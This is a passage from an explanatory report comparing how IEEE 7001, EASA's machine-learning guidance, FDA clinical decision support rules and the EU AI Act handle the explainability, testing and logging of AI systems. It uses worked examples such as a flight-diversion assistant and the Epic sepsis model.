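The principles name four aims but set no pass mark for any of them. The first requires only that an explanation exists, whatever its quality. An assessor who confirms that a robot has a "why" function has therefore checked the first principle but not the second or third.

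ISO/IEC 12792, a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, became a European standard in 2025. It sorts the information that people may need about an AI system into several levels (ISO/IEC, 2025). The context level includes the system's effects on society and the environment. The system level includes its intended purposes, limitations, logging and access to internal elements. The model level includes the type of technology and what the model depends on. A hospital and a supplier could use these terms to make sure they mean the same thing by "logging", but they would still have to agree on how much to log and how to check it.

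ISO/IEC TS 6254, also published in 2025, mainly catalogues methods for making machine-learning models explainable, organised around what different people need from an explanation. It could help nextVac's engineers find a way to build a "why" function. It is a technical specification, which ISO often publishes when a subject is too unsettled for a full international standard.

### Adding a test to each level

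A certifier can keep the grades and add the missing tests. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for records of AI output, suggests a useful format. It defines six conformance levels and lists what meeting each one does not establish. For example, the "Grounded" level requires traceable links between an answer's claims and their evidence, with a note that a link doesn't establish that the evidence caused the answer.

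The investigators' levels in IEEE 7001 could have similar notes, along with a test for each:

| Level | What may still be wrong | A test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recording is too poor to show what mattered | Stage a scene in bad light and ask a viewer what was there |
| 2 | The entries are too far apart | Create a change that lasts 0.1 seconds and look for it in the log |
| 3 | Some decisions never reach the log | Trigger a known decision, such as suppressed braking, and look for it |
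| 4 | The logged reason is false | Remove the stated cause, repeat the situation and see whether the decision changes |
| 5 | The tools don't help | Give them to half of the investigators and compare the two halves' findings |

Suppose the hospital robot logs that it stopped because of a trolley on its left. The tester moves the trolley and repeats the run. If the robot stops in the same place, the logged reason was probably false or incomplete. However, a second factor, such as a person on the robot's right, may also have been enough to stop it, so the tester should begin with situations that contain only one reason to stop.

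A few successful runs don't show that the log is reliable in everyday use. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* distinguishes sample records, which demonstrate a capability, from evidence that a system's records consistently meet a level. As a rough guide, using the arithmetic for rare braking faults, a certifier who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds every one correctly logged can be 95% confident that the log gets fewer than about 1 in 100 wrong.

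## European aviation: explainability as a set of certification objectives

IEEE 7001 leaves each certifier to choose the levels and supply the tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted more specific guidance. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, lists 19 objectives for companies seeking approval for a machine-learning system, covering what people should be able to learn about the system. The paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects and intended it as the basis for formal rules.

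One of EASA's examples is an assistant that proposes where to divert a flight. Suppose the assistant is a neural network trained on past and simulated diversions, and a passenger shows signs of a heart attack. Airport A is 12 minutes away and airport B is 19, but the assistant recommends B. The pilots have a minute or two to decide whether to follow the recommendation. An investigator might later have months to work out why the assistant recommended B.

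### Two groups of recipients

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Suitable detail and timing depend on the audience, so EASA divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and safety investigators, who want detailed information about the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. They want to anticipate what it will do and understand what it has just done.

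Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover the first kind of explainability. EASA expects it at every level of automation, and in more depth for more critical systems. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover the second kind, which depends on how the person and the system share the work.

IEEE 7001 gives certifiers and investigators separate scales, while EASA groups them with the engineers. The grouping could hide differences in their needs, since an investigator may need data that only a recorder can supply. EXP-01 partly corrects for this because the applicant (the company seeking approval) should list each recipient and their role, responsibilities and expected expertise.

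### What engineers and certifiers should be able to learn

Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of these recipients needs explained. EASA expects the explanations at least to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviour. The diversion assistant could realistically be biased. If past crews favoured airports where their airline had staff and spare parts, the network may have learned to do the same, and a sick passenger could end up at the airport most convenient for the airline.

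Under EXP-03, applicants should identify the methods that will meet these needs. Some methods explain the whole model, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate one part of an image network. Others explain a single output, such as the choice of airport B. For single outputs, EASA mentions local approximation, pictures of activations, and saliency maps. Some saliency maps look much the same whether or not the network has been trained. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects it to change with research.

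The next four objectives deal with warning signs:

- **EXP-04:** the system reports how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of its uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** it checks that its inputs are within its operating domain.
- **EXP-06:** it checks that its outputs stay within the performance limits set for it.
- **EXP-07:** it checks that its confidence is high enough.

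A certifier can test the assistant's confidence figure against expert judgment. Suppose the assistant reports 90% confidence in each of 400 simulated diversions, and a panel of experienced captains agrees with 340 of its choices, or 85%. If the 90% figure were accurate, the standard error of the agreement rate would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The 5-point shortfall is more than three times that, so the assistant is probably overconfident.

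A neural network can report high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training data, so a confidence score can't replace a check on the inputs. EASA wants that check to cover both the range of the inputs and their distribution. For example, the training data may include runways as short as 1,800 metres and airports as high as 2,500 metres, but no short runway at a high airport. A check on how the inputs occur together could catch that gap, which separate range checks would miss.

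### Recording for investigators

The objective of EXP-09 is to record the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved, and to provide a way to retrieve it. Airlines use the record to monitor the safety of their operations, manufacturers use it to watch for problems such as inputs drifting away from the training data, and official investigators use it to reconstruct accidents. Recording should start automatically and continue for as long as the system operates.

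EASA suggests that the record should allow accident investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find where communication between the crew and the system broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour. It may need to include voices, or images of what people did at their workstations. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. The applicant also supplies the tools and documents for converting the data into a readable form, which would make investigators less dependent on the company than they were in Tempe.

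A record of inputs and outputs would reach only level 2 on IEEE 7001's scale for investigators, which would not have been enough in Tempe. It might be enough for the diversion assistant, because a network with a few dozen inputs is easy to rerun, and the rerun would show how close airport A came to being chosen. A system that processes video from several cameras would produce far more data, so its manufacturer would have a stronger reason to log the internal states directly.

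The objectives also seem to leave a gap in accident records. EXP-08 adds the results of the confidence and domain checks to the data recorded for routine safety monitoring, which EASA notes doesn't require a crash-protected recorder. The suggestions for accident records don't mention these results by name. An applicant who followed the text literally could therefore lose them in a crash, although EASA allows one recorder to serve both purposes. A certifier could prevent this by asking for the results to be stored in crash-protected memory too.

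### What the crew should be able to learn

Under EXP-10, the applicant should determine how much explanation the crew needs for each output that matters to their task. For example, the assistant might show its chosen airport, an arrival time and the remaining fuel. The crew needs a reason for the choice of airport, but for the arrival time they may need only the source of the wind forecast.

EASA suggests that an explanation could contain the system's goal, the assumptions and context behind its training, its reasoning in this case, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. For the diversion, the explanation might show that the assistant weighed medical urgency against landing conditions and used a weather report that was 20 minutes old. Nobody could read all of this during a busy descent, so the applicant has to choose what to include.

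EASA proposes five attributes for judging operational explanations. The last column of the table gives a possible test of each for the diversion assistant.

| Attribute | What EASA expects | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | The user perceives the explanation correctly and can act on it | Show it to pilots in a simulator for a few seconds, then ask them to restate it |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | The user can judge from it whether the decision is appropriate | Mix good and bad recommendations, and see whether pilots tell them apart better with explanations |
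| Level of abstraction (EXP-13, EXP-14) | The detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and users can adjust it if the system allows customisation | Compare short and long versions at low and high workload |
| Timeliness (EXP-15, EXP-16) | It comes at a useful moment, with more on request | Record whether pilots read it before they decide |
| Validity (EXP-17) | The explanation is valid for each relevant output | Change the stated cause and see whether the recommendation changes |

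EASA's standard for relevance is that the recipient should be able to use an explanation to assess the decision. An IEEE 7001 assessor only has to find that an explanation is present. The heat maps in the Michigan chest X-ray experiment would probably have failed EASA's standard, because they didn't reliably help clinicians recognise a biased model.

EASA's guidance on how much detail an explanation should give is weaker in one respect. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with little trust may want more information before they accept its decision. An applicant who measures success by acceptance will count a persuasive explanation of a bad diversion as a good explanation. Elsewhere, EASA recognises that some explanations should lower trust, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning.

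EASA wants the system to tell the crew before it does anything that affects the flight. This would include lowering the landing gear, for example, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would have it given afterwards. The crew then has to rely on what it learned about the system in training, which EASA calls latent explainability. Safety in these situations therefore depends on earlier testing and training, and hardly at all on the explanation.

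Two more objectives concern warnings to the crew. EXP-18 calls for training in what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions. EXP-19 calls for the system to alert the crew to unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act. The warnings in the apartment-price experiments give some support for this approach.

### Validity, the attribute without a suggested test

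EXP-17 is a single sentence stating that the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which EASA suggests no means of compliance, meaning a way for the applicant to show that it has met the objective. It is also the attribute closest to faithfulness, and the others are of little use without it, because a clear, well-timed explanation that gives the wrong reason will still mislead the crew.

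Local approximation, one of the methods EASA lists, shows how this could happen. The method makes small changes to the inputs of one case and fits a simple formula to the effect on the output. Suppose the network treats any airport with a crosswind above 30 knots as unusable, and the crosswind at airport A is 36 knots. The explanation tool tries values from 33 to 39 knots. All are above the limit, so the score for A doesn't change, and the tool assigns no influence to crosswind. Small changes in runway length do affect the score for B, so the tool displays an explanation to the pilots that the assistant chose B for its longer runway.

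A certifier could expose the error with two queries. Lowering the crosswind at A to 20 knots switches the recommendation to A, although the explanation didn't mention wind. Making the two airports' runways equally long leaves the recommendation at B, although runway length was the stated reason. Neither query requires access to the weights. Repeating the test over many simulated flights would show how often the explanations are wrong, and whether the errors cluster in bad weather, when pilots are most likely to need the assistant.

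Aircraft designers often replace a slow physics simulation with a faster surrogate model, which EASA describes as "another step away from reality". EASA has two extra objectives for this case. Under SU-01, the applicant should record how accurate the original simulation is, so that someone can verify the surrogate's accuracy. Under SU-02, the applicant should document and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EXP-17 has no counterpart to these objectives, although an explanation based on a local approximation is likewise a step away from the network. The applicant could report how often the explanation correctly predicts the network's response to a changed input, and the certifier could set a minimum.

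Products similar to the diversion assistant already exist. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists in a competition at an EASA conference in September 2026. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions and that the software is meant to make its reasoning traceable to the crew. To meet EXP-17, a company would also have to show that the output came from the reasoning the crew can trace.

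### More authority, more explanation, until nobody is there

How much the end user needs explained depends on the AI level, EASA's measure of how much authority the system has:

| Level | Who is in charge | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person decides and acts, with better information | A display that helps pilots spot other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces |
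| 1B | The person decides and acts, with suggestions | The diversion assistant | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system carries out agreed tasks under the person's oversight | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it decides and does, with explanations that don't take too much effort to absorb |
| 2B | Person and system share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss, negotiate and argue |
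| 3A | The system decides and acts, and the person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

The same diversion software could fall into different levels depending on what it is allowed to do. If it only displays the weather at nearby airports more clearly, it is probably Level 1A. If it recommends an airport, it is Level 1B. If it also enters the new route itself, with the pilots able to stop it, it is Level 2. A simple network could therefore need more explanation than a much more complex one if it is allowed to do more.

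Explanations carry the most risk at Level 2B, where the system uses them to persuade the pilot. In complex situations, EASA wants the system to detect when the pilot's plan is worse than an available alternative, propose the alternative and give reasons for it. The system must also be able to accept a refusal. This could help a pilot who is under stress and has fixed on one solution, but the system would present a wrong proposal just as persuasively.

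The objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators still apply at Level 3B. Because nobody is on board to notice a strange decision, the certifier's examination beforehand and the recorded data afterwards matter more than at any other level.

### Why testing has to come first

Most aviation software is approved through traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers are expected to be able to trace each requirement to the code and back. They can't do this with a neural network, because no requirement specifies an individual weight, and nobody can work out from the requirements what the network will output. The paper attributes the problem to networks not being deterministic, which is misleading, since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input.

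EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a planned process for showing that errors in the training process have been found and corrected. The applicant checks that the data are correct, complete and representative of the operating domain. It then shows that the model performs well enough on data not used in training, remains stable under small disturbances, and still works after engineers install it in the real system.

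EASA makes confidence in a system's performance a precondition of explainability, stating that without it "AI explainability is impractical". It doesn't develop the argument, but the example of an assistant that recommends diversion airports shows why the precondition is reasonable. If the assistant says that the crosswind at airport A is too strong, the pilots can check the wind. But only testing over many flights can show whether it ranks airports well in general, because a badly trained network could give a true and sensible reason for one choice and overlook something important about the next.

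Learning assurance also depends on explainability, since EASA expects explanation methods to support it. Good data management might not have revealed the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, because the records were accurate. The same could be true of the assistant's bias toward airports that suit the airline.

EASA also admits that learning assurance may not make a complex model's inner design transparent enough, particularly a neural network's. It says applicants who can't fully open the "black box" should reduce the remaining risk by other means. EASA will also limit where machine learning can be used at first, regardless of how well a model can be explained. It will accept machine-learning components only below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, in which the training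 data have no correct answers attached, it will start with level D, where a failure would have only minor effects.

### Explanations for air traffic controllers

Requiring nothing beyond existing rules gives air traffic controllers less protection than pilots. An airliner's flight deck must already meet a European certification specification, CS 25.1302, meant to prevent pilot errors and help crews manage those that still occur. EASA notes that no equivalent human-factors requirement covers air traffic management equipment. For a Level 1A tool in a control room, EASA can only refer applicants to material from European research and air navigation bodies.

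Researchers are already using EASA's categories to design tools for controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a decision aid for traffic en route between airports, with a layer that explains its advice. The paper attributes three types of explainability to EASA, for developers, end users, and the people who govern and maintain the system, but Issue 2 combines the first and third. The aid learns by trial and error, a technique that Issue 2 left for a later edition.

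The project presents explanations mainly as a way to build controllers' trust. Meeting EASA's relevance objective requires different evidence, showing whether controllers get better at telling good advice from bad. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from a partnership that includes the UK air navigation company NATS, cites human-in-the-loop tests of AI agents under a regulated assessment framework. Such tests can show how well an agent handles traffic, but an agent that handles traffic well could still give poor explanations.

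A suitable experiment would give controllers simulated traffic and a mixture of correct and incorrect advice, with explanations for half of the cases. Its size depends on how large a benefit the applicant expects. Suppose explanations halve the share of wrong advice that controllers follow, from 36% to 18%, as in the Milan mammography experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

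n = 7.84 × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.18² ≈ 91

decisions on incorrect advice. If the benefit is closer to the 2.2 points of accuracy in the Michigan experiment, the same formula gives about 7,600. Each controller would make many of these decisions, and one person's decisions resemble each other, so the real numbers would be higher. A small trial that finds no benefit therefore says little, but it would be enough to check a claim that explanations prevent half of all errors.

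### From concept paper to draft rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), they are meant to prepare for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). They also carry the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements of the framework, which applies to all aviation sectors and classifies systems by how much authority they have.

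The proposal is not yet in force. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that on 10 September EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Until then, applicants can see EASA's general expectations but not exactly how they will apply to a cockpit or a control tower.

Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) also described a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with an end user or contributing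 to a decision.

The draft appears to keep the basic structure of the explainability objectives. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that it still separates operational from development explainability. The main change is that the objectives now cover large language models, with strict limits on how critical their use can be. Because these models are fluent, the lack of a test for validity matters more.

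Level 3 also changes who receives the information. The blog post describes two new forms of oversight. In one, a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, and so depends heavily on the confidence and domain checks working. In the other, a separate automated system does the monitoring in place of a human. The numerical results of the checks would probably be more useful to that system than an explanation in words.

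A smaller change may come from the ethics part of the framework. Waller's chart of planned revisions, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes a note to move "interaction with AI" into the explainability objectives. This might mean telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, but the chart doesn't include the new wording.

The missing test for validity could still come from industry. EASA plans to fill in its suggested means of compliance using research, experience from certification projects and industry standards. One of those standards, ED-324 from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, was in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December.

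## US clinical software: when the basis of a recommendation must be reviewable

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation if the professionals can review the basis for the advice themselves. Developers of software that is still regulated mostly have to show that it works, and its reasoning can stay opaque. EASA, by contrast, expects explanations from the systems it approves.

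### Four conditions for the exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), the software industry feared that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was about to regulate stand-alone medical software broadly, and pressed Congress to clarify the law. The Act removed five categories of software from the legal definition of a device, including clinical decision support, which helps professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease.

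Decision-support software has to meet four conditions to qualify. The examples in this table come from the agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
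| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses the scan itself |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Ranks treatment options for arthritis | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |
| 4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it | Shows which guideline it applied and how the patient matched it | Doesn't show which facts most influenced the recommendation |

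Software that analyses an X-ray is therefore always a device, however good its heat maps are. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is also always a device. After giving notice and inviting comments, the health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a program that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. It issued a corrected version on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, compares the revision with the 2022 text and concludes that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

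The clearest change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA read the third condition as requiring a list of options, even if only one made clinical sense. It still reads the law that way but no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA could reverse this policy without a new law. Covington also notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

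Time-critical software is still outside the exemption, but for a different reason. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded it under the third condition, and critics replied that the statute doesn't mention urgency. The FDA now excludes it under the fourth, because a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke can benefit from the new policy, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", so developers have to guess where the cutoff falls between these two cases.

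The new guidance also puts more weight on usability. It advises developers to show the most decision-relevant information first, with more detail available as appropriate. The guidance barely mentions AI. It lists machine learning as one of several approaches that a developer might describe to users, but the FDA doesn't explain how a machine-learning model could meet the fourth condition.

### Two lists of options, one of them exempt

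The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and on what data. Each output should, under the same advice, come with the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The advice applies to proprietary software too.

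One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. The program applies published practice guidelines to the diagnosis, test results and demographics in the patient's record. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches the criteria for each treatment, and reports missing information. If it lists a transplant, for example, the screen might show the criterion, the test result that met it, and a note that the record contains no recent heart examination. A kidney specialist could then check the criterion, order the examination, and consider that the patient has already refused surgery.

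An example on the other side of the line lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It works from the patient's record and the written mammogram report, so it doesn't analyse an image. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and has published summary performance figures. The use isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The program is still a device, because it fails the fourth condition in three ways:

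- The doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record or the report.
- The developer hasn't given details of how independent the development and validation data were, such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The doctor therefore can't judge whether the results apply to other patients.
- Nothing shows which variables most influenced the recommendation.

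The developer could fill the first two gaps by revising the documents, without changing the model. How to fill the third depends on the kind of model. With an additive model like the one for pneumonia, the developer could list the largest terms for each patient. With a neural network, the list would have to come from a post hoc explanation, which may be wrong. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether they meet the condition, but it doesn't suggest testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

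### What the FDA asks of software that is a device

The most detailed account of what the FDA wants to see for AI-enabled devices is a draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers the whole life of a device and asks for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the manufacturer should provide |
|---|---|
| Tested outputs | Performance figures with confidence intervals, overall and for subgroups such as age, sex, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment |
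| Development records | Where the data came from, how much there was, who decided the right answers, how training worked, and which version the manufacturer tested |
| Internals | A description of the model's architecture, features and parameters |
| Users' performance | Evidence that users correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the information they need |

Test results for the software's outputs are the decisive evidence. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and warns that good average results can hide poor ones in a subgroup. But small subgroups are hard to assess. If a device detects 90% of cancers among 500 patients who have cancer, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If only 40 of those patients are under 50 and the detection rate among them is also 90%, the margin for that group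 is about 9 points, so the device could be missing nearly one in five of their cancers.

Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the internals in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This is a demanding standard for documentation, but it doesn't give reviewers the trained model to examine. A model built from the description could be just as accurate as the original and have different faults. The items to describe include "model parameters", but the draft doesn't specify whether this means every weight.

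The FDA's draft treats missing or misunderstood information as a risk in its own right. Manufacturers who rely on the display or label to control a risk may need to test whether users understand that display or label. Such testing would go further than IEEE 7001, whose assessors only check that a transparency feature is present.

The label should state that the device contains AI, what the device does, what inputs it needs and what its output means. It should also describe the data, the performance in important subgroups and all known limitations. For example, when the model suggests a rare form of a disease as a diagnosis, the doctor should know if the training data included only a few patients with that form.

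The FDA had already set out its general approach with its Canadian and British counterparts in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. MHRA, the British regulator, published the text under the same title, and its copy is dated June 2024. The principles cover who needs information, why they need it, what to include, and where, when and how to provide it. The audience includes doctors who use the device and their patients. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate known biases, failure modes and groups of patients missing from the data, and to tell users when an update changes the device.

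The three regulators define a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and they consider it valuable to share when it is "available and easily understood". Sharing the logic is therefore desirable for a regulated device, but software qualifies for the exemption only if the basis of its recommendations is reviewable. This difference makes sense because the FDA doesn't check exempt software before doctors use it.

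The lifecycle guidance was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after the FDA issued it. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026, for documents it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways.

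The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which can produce text such as a diagnosis and the reasons for it. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based".

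### What outcome data showed about the Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a proprietary sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, before outsiders had thoroughly tested it. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when a score rose above a chosen threshold.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

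| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Many of those with sepsis were already receiving treatment, and only 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert could have helped them treat sooner.

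The researchers needed only the scores and the patients' records. The study covered one health system, and Epic objected that it ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The lack of tuning may explain some of the missed cases and false alarms at one threshold, but moving the threshold can't change the AUC.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. An antibiotic order is a poor warning sign because it usually means a doctor already suspects an infection.

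A later Michigan study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found an AUC of 0.62 when it counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to roughly 0.5, no better than guessing, when the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. A list of the model's inputs could have raised this concern much earlier, but measuring how serious it was required outcome data.

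Under the current guidance, software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm is a device, so a manufacturer seeking authorisation would have to provide evidence of its performance. The draft lifecycle guidance would also encourage testing at several sites, which might have revealed the problem before hospitals relied on the alerts.

### How much the public can see

Hospitals and outside researchers usually see much less evidence than the FDA does, and depend largely on the summary the agency publishes when it authorises a device. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) scored these summaries for 1,012 AI-enabled devices. Its 17-point scale covers items such as the source and size of the datasets, patient demographics and measures of accuracy.

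The average score was 3.3. More than nine in ten summaries didn't give the source of the training data, and about nine in ten didn't give the amount. Around three quarters left out the source and size of the test data. Over half reported no measure of performance, and nearly half mentioned no clinical study. Devices authorised after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher.

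Hospitals can't tell from a low-scoring summary whether a device was tested on patients like theirs. Manufacturers may have submitted the missing details confidentially, so a low score doesn't show that the device is unsafe or that the FDA approved it without evidence. The FDA's draft includes a sample summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance. Manufacturers that adopted it would fill many of these gaps without disclosing any weights.

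### Whether clinicians can do the reviewing

The case for the exemption is that a professional who can see why a program made a recommendation can reject a bad one. Doctors have information that the program lacks, such as what the patient said that morning. A doctor who saw that a pneumonia model had lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because of asthma would have good reason to ignore the score. The exemption also spares the makers of simple tools the cost of regulation. If a program looks up drug interactions in approved labelling, a pharmacist can check the results against that labelling, and a clinical trial would add little.

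The objection is that busy clinicians won't do the review. A program can meet the fourth condition even if nobody opens the explanation, because the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. Time is one obstacle, since a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking one recommendation for each will need an extra hour. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks cancer drugs, and the basis for its rankings includes the full reports of the clinical studies, which nobody could read in three minutes.

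Clinicians may also accept bad advice even when they look at the explanation, as many did in the Michigan experiment with a biased model. The FDA acknowledges this tendency, called automation bias, and says it increases when people have to act urgently, which is why the agency excludes time-critical software. For all other software, the FDA simply states in its examples that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". This may be true of a specialist planning treatment for kidney disease, but it is doubtful in a crowded clinic.

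Reviewing recommendations one at a time also can't reveal cases where a program should have made a recommendation and didn't. At Michigan Medicine, 1,709 of the hospital stays with sepsis produced no alert at the threshold studied, so there was no recommendation to review. Exempt software can fail the same way, for instance if a drug-interaction checker omits an interaction. To find such omissions, someone has to compare the program's output with a reference list or with patient outcomes.

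The objection is strongest for software that learned its recommendations from data. A doctor can compare a program's advice with the published guideline it applies, but can't check what a model learned from 100,000 cases, even by reading about those cases. The exemption is therefore easier to justify for software that applies a guideline, although the FDA's conditions don't formally distinguish between the two kinds.

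Before claiming the exemption, a developer could test the software on clinicians working at their normal pace, mixing good and bad advice as in the trial suggested for air traffic controllers. The test should also record how often clinicians open the explanation. If explanations don't help them reject more of the bad advice, the ability to review the basis isn't protecting patients, and the developer should have to show that the recommendations themselves are reliable.

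## The EU AI Act: documents and tests first, source code last

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering most uses of AI, requires companies to show different things to different recipients, whereas the US exemption for medical software concerns only the health professional. Under the Act, authorities and independent assessors start with documents, data and tests, and can access the source code or the trained model only if those are not enough.

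The Act's main transparency duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure.

Suppose an electricity company uses a neural network to choose which districts to cut off when demand threatens to bring down the whole grid. The network is a safety component in the electricity supply, so it is high-risk under Annex III. Under the Act, the firm that developed the network is the provider and the electricity company is the deployer.

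### Four duties and their recipients

In the 2024 text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, four articles determine most of what a provider has to expose:

| Duty | What it exposes | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Development records, including a written description of the internals | Authorities and assessment bodies |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Inputs, outputs or internal states, depending on what the provider decides to record | The deployer and the provider, and authorities on request |
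| Information for use (Article 13) | Accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | The deployer |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whatever a person needs to notice a fault and step in | The deployer's staff |

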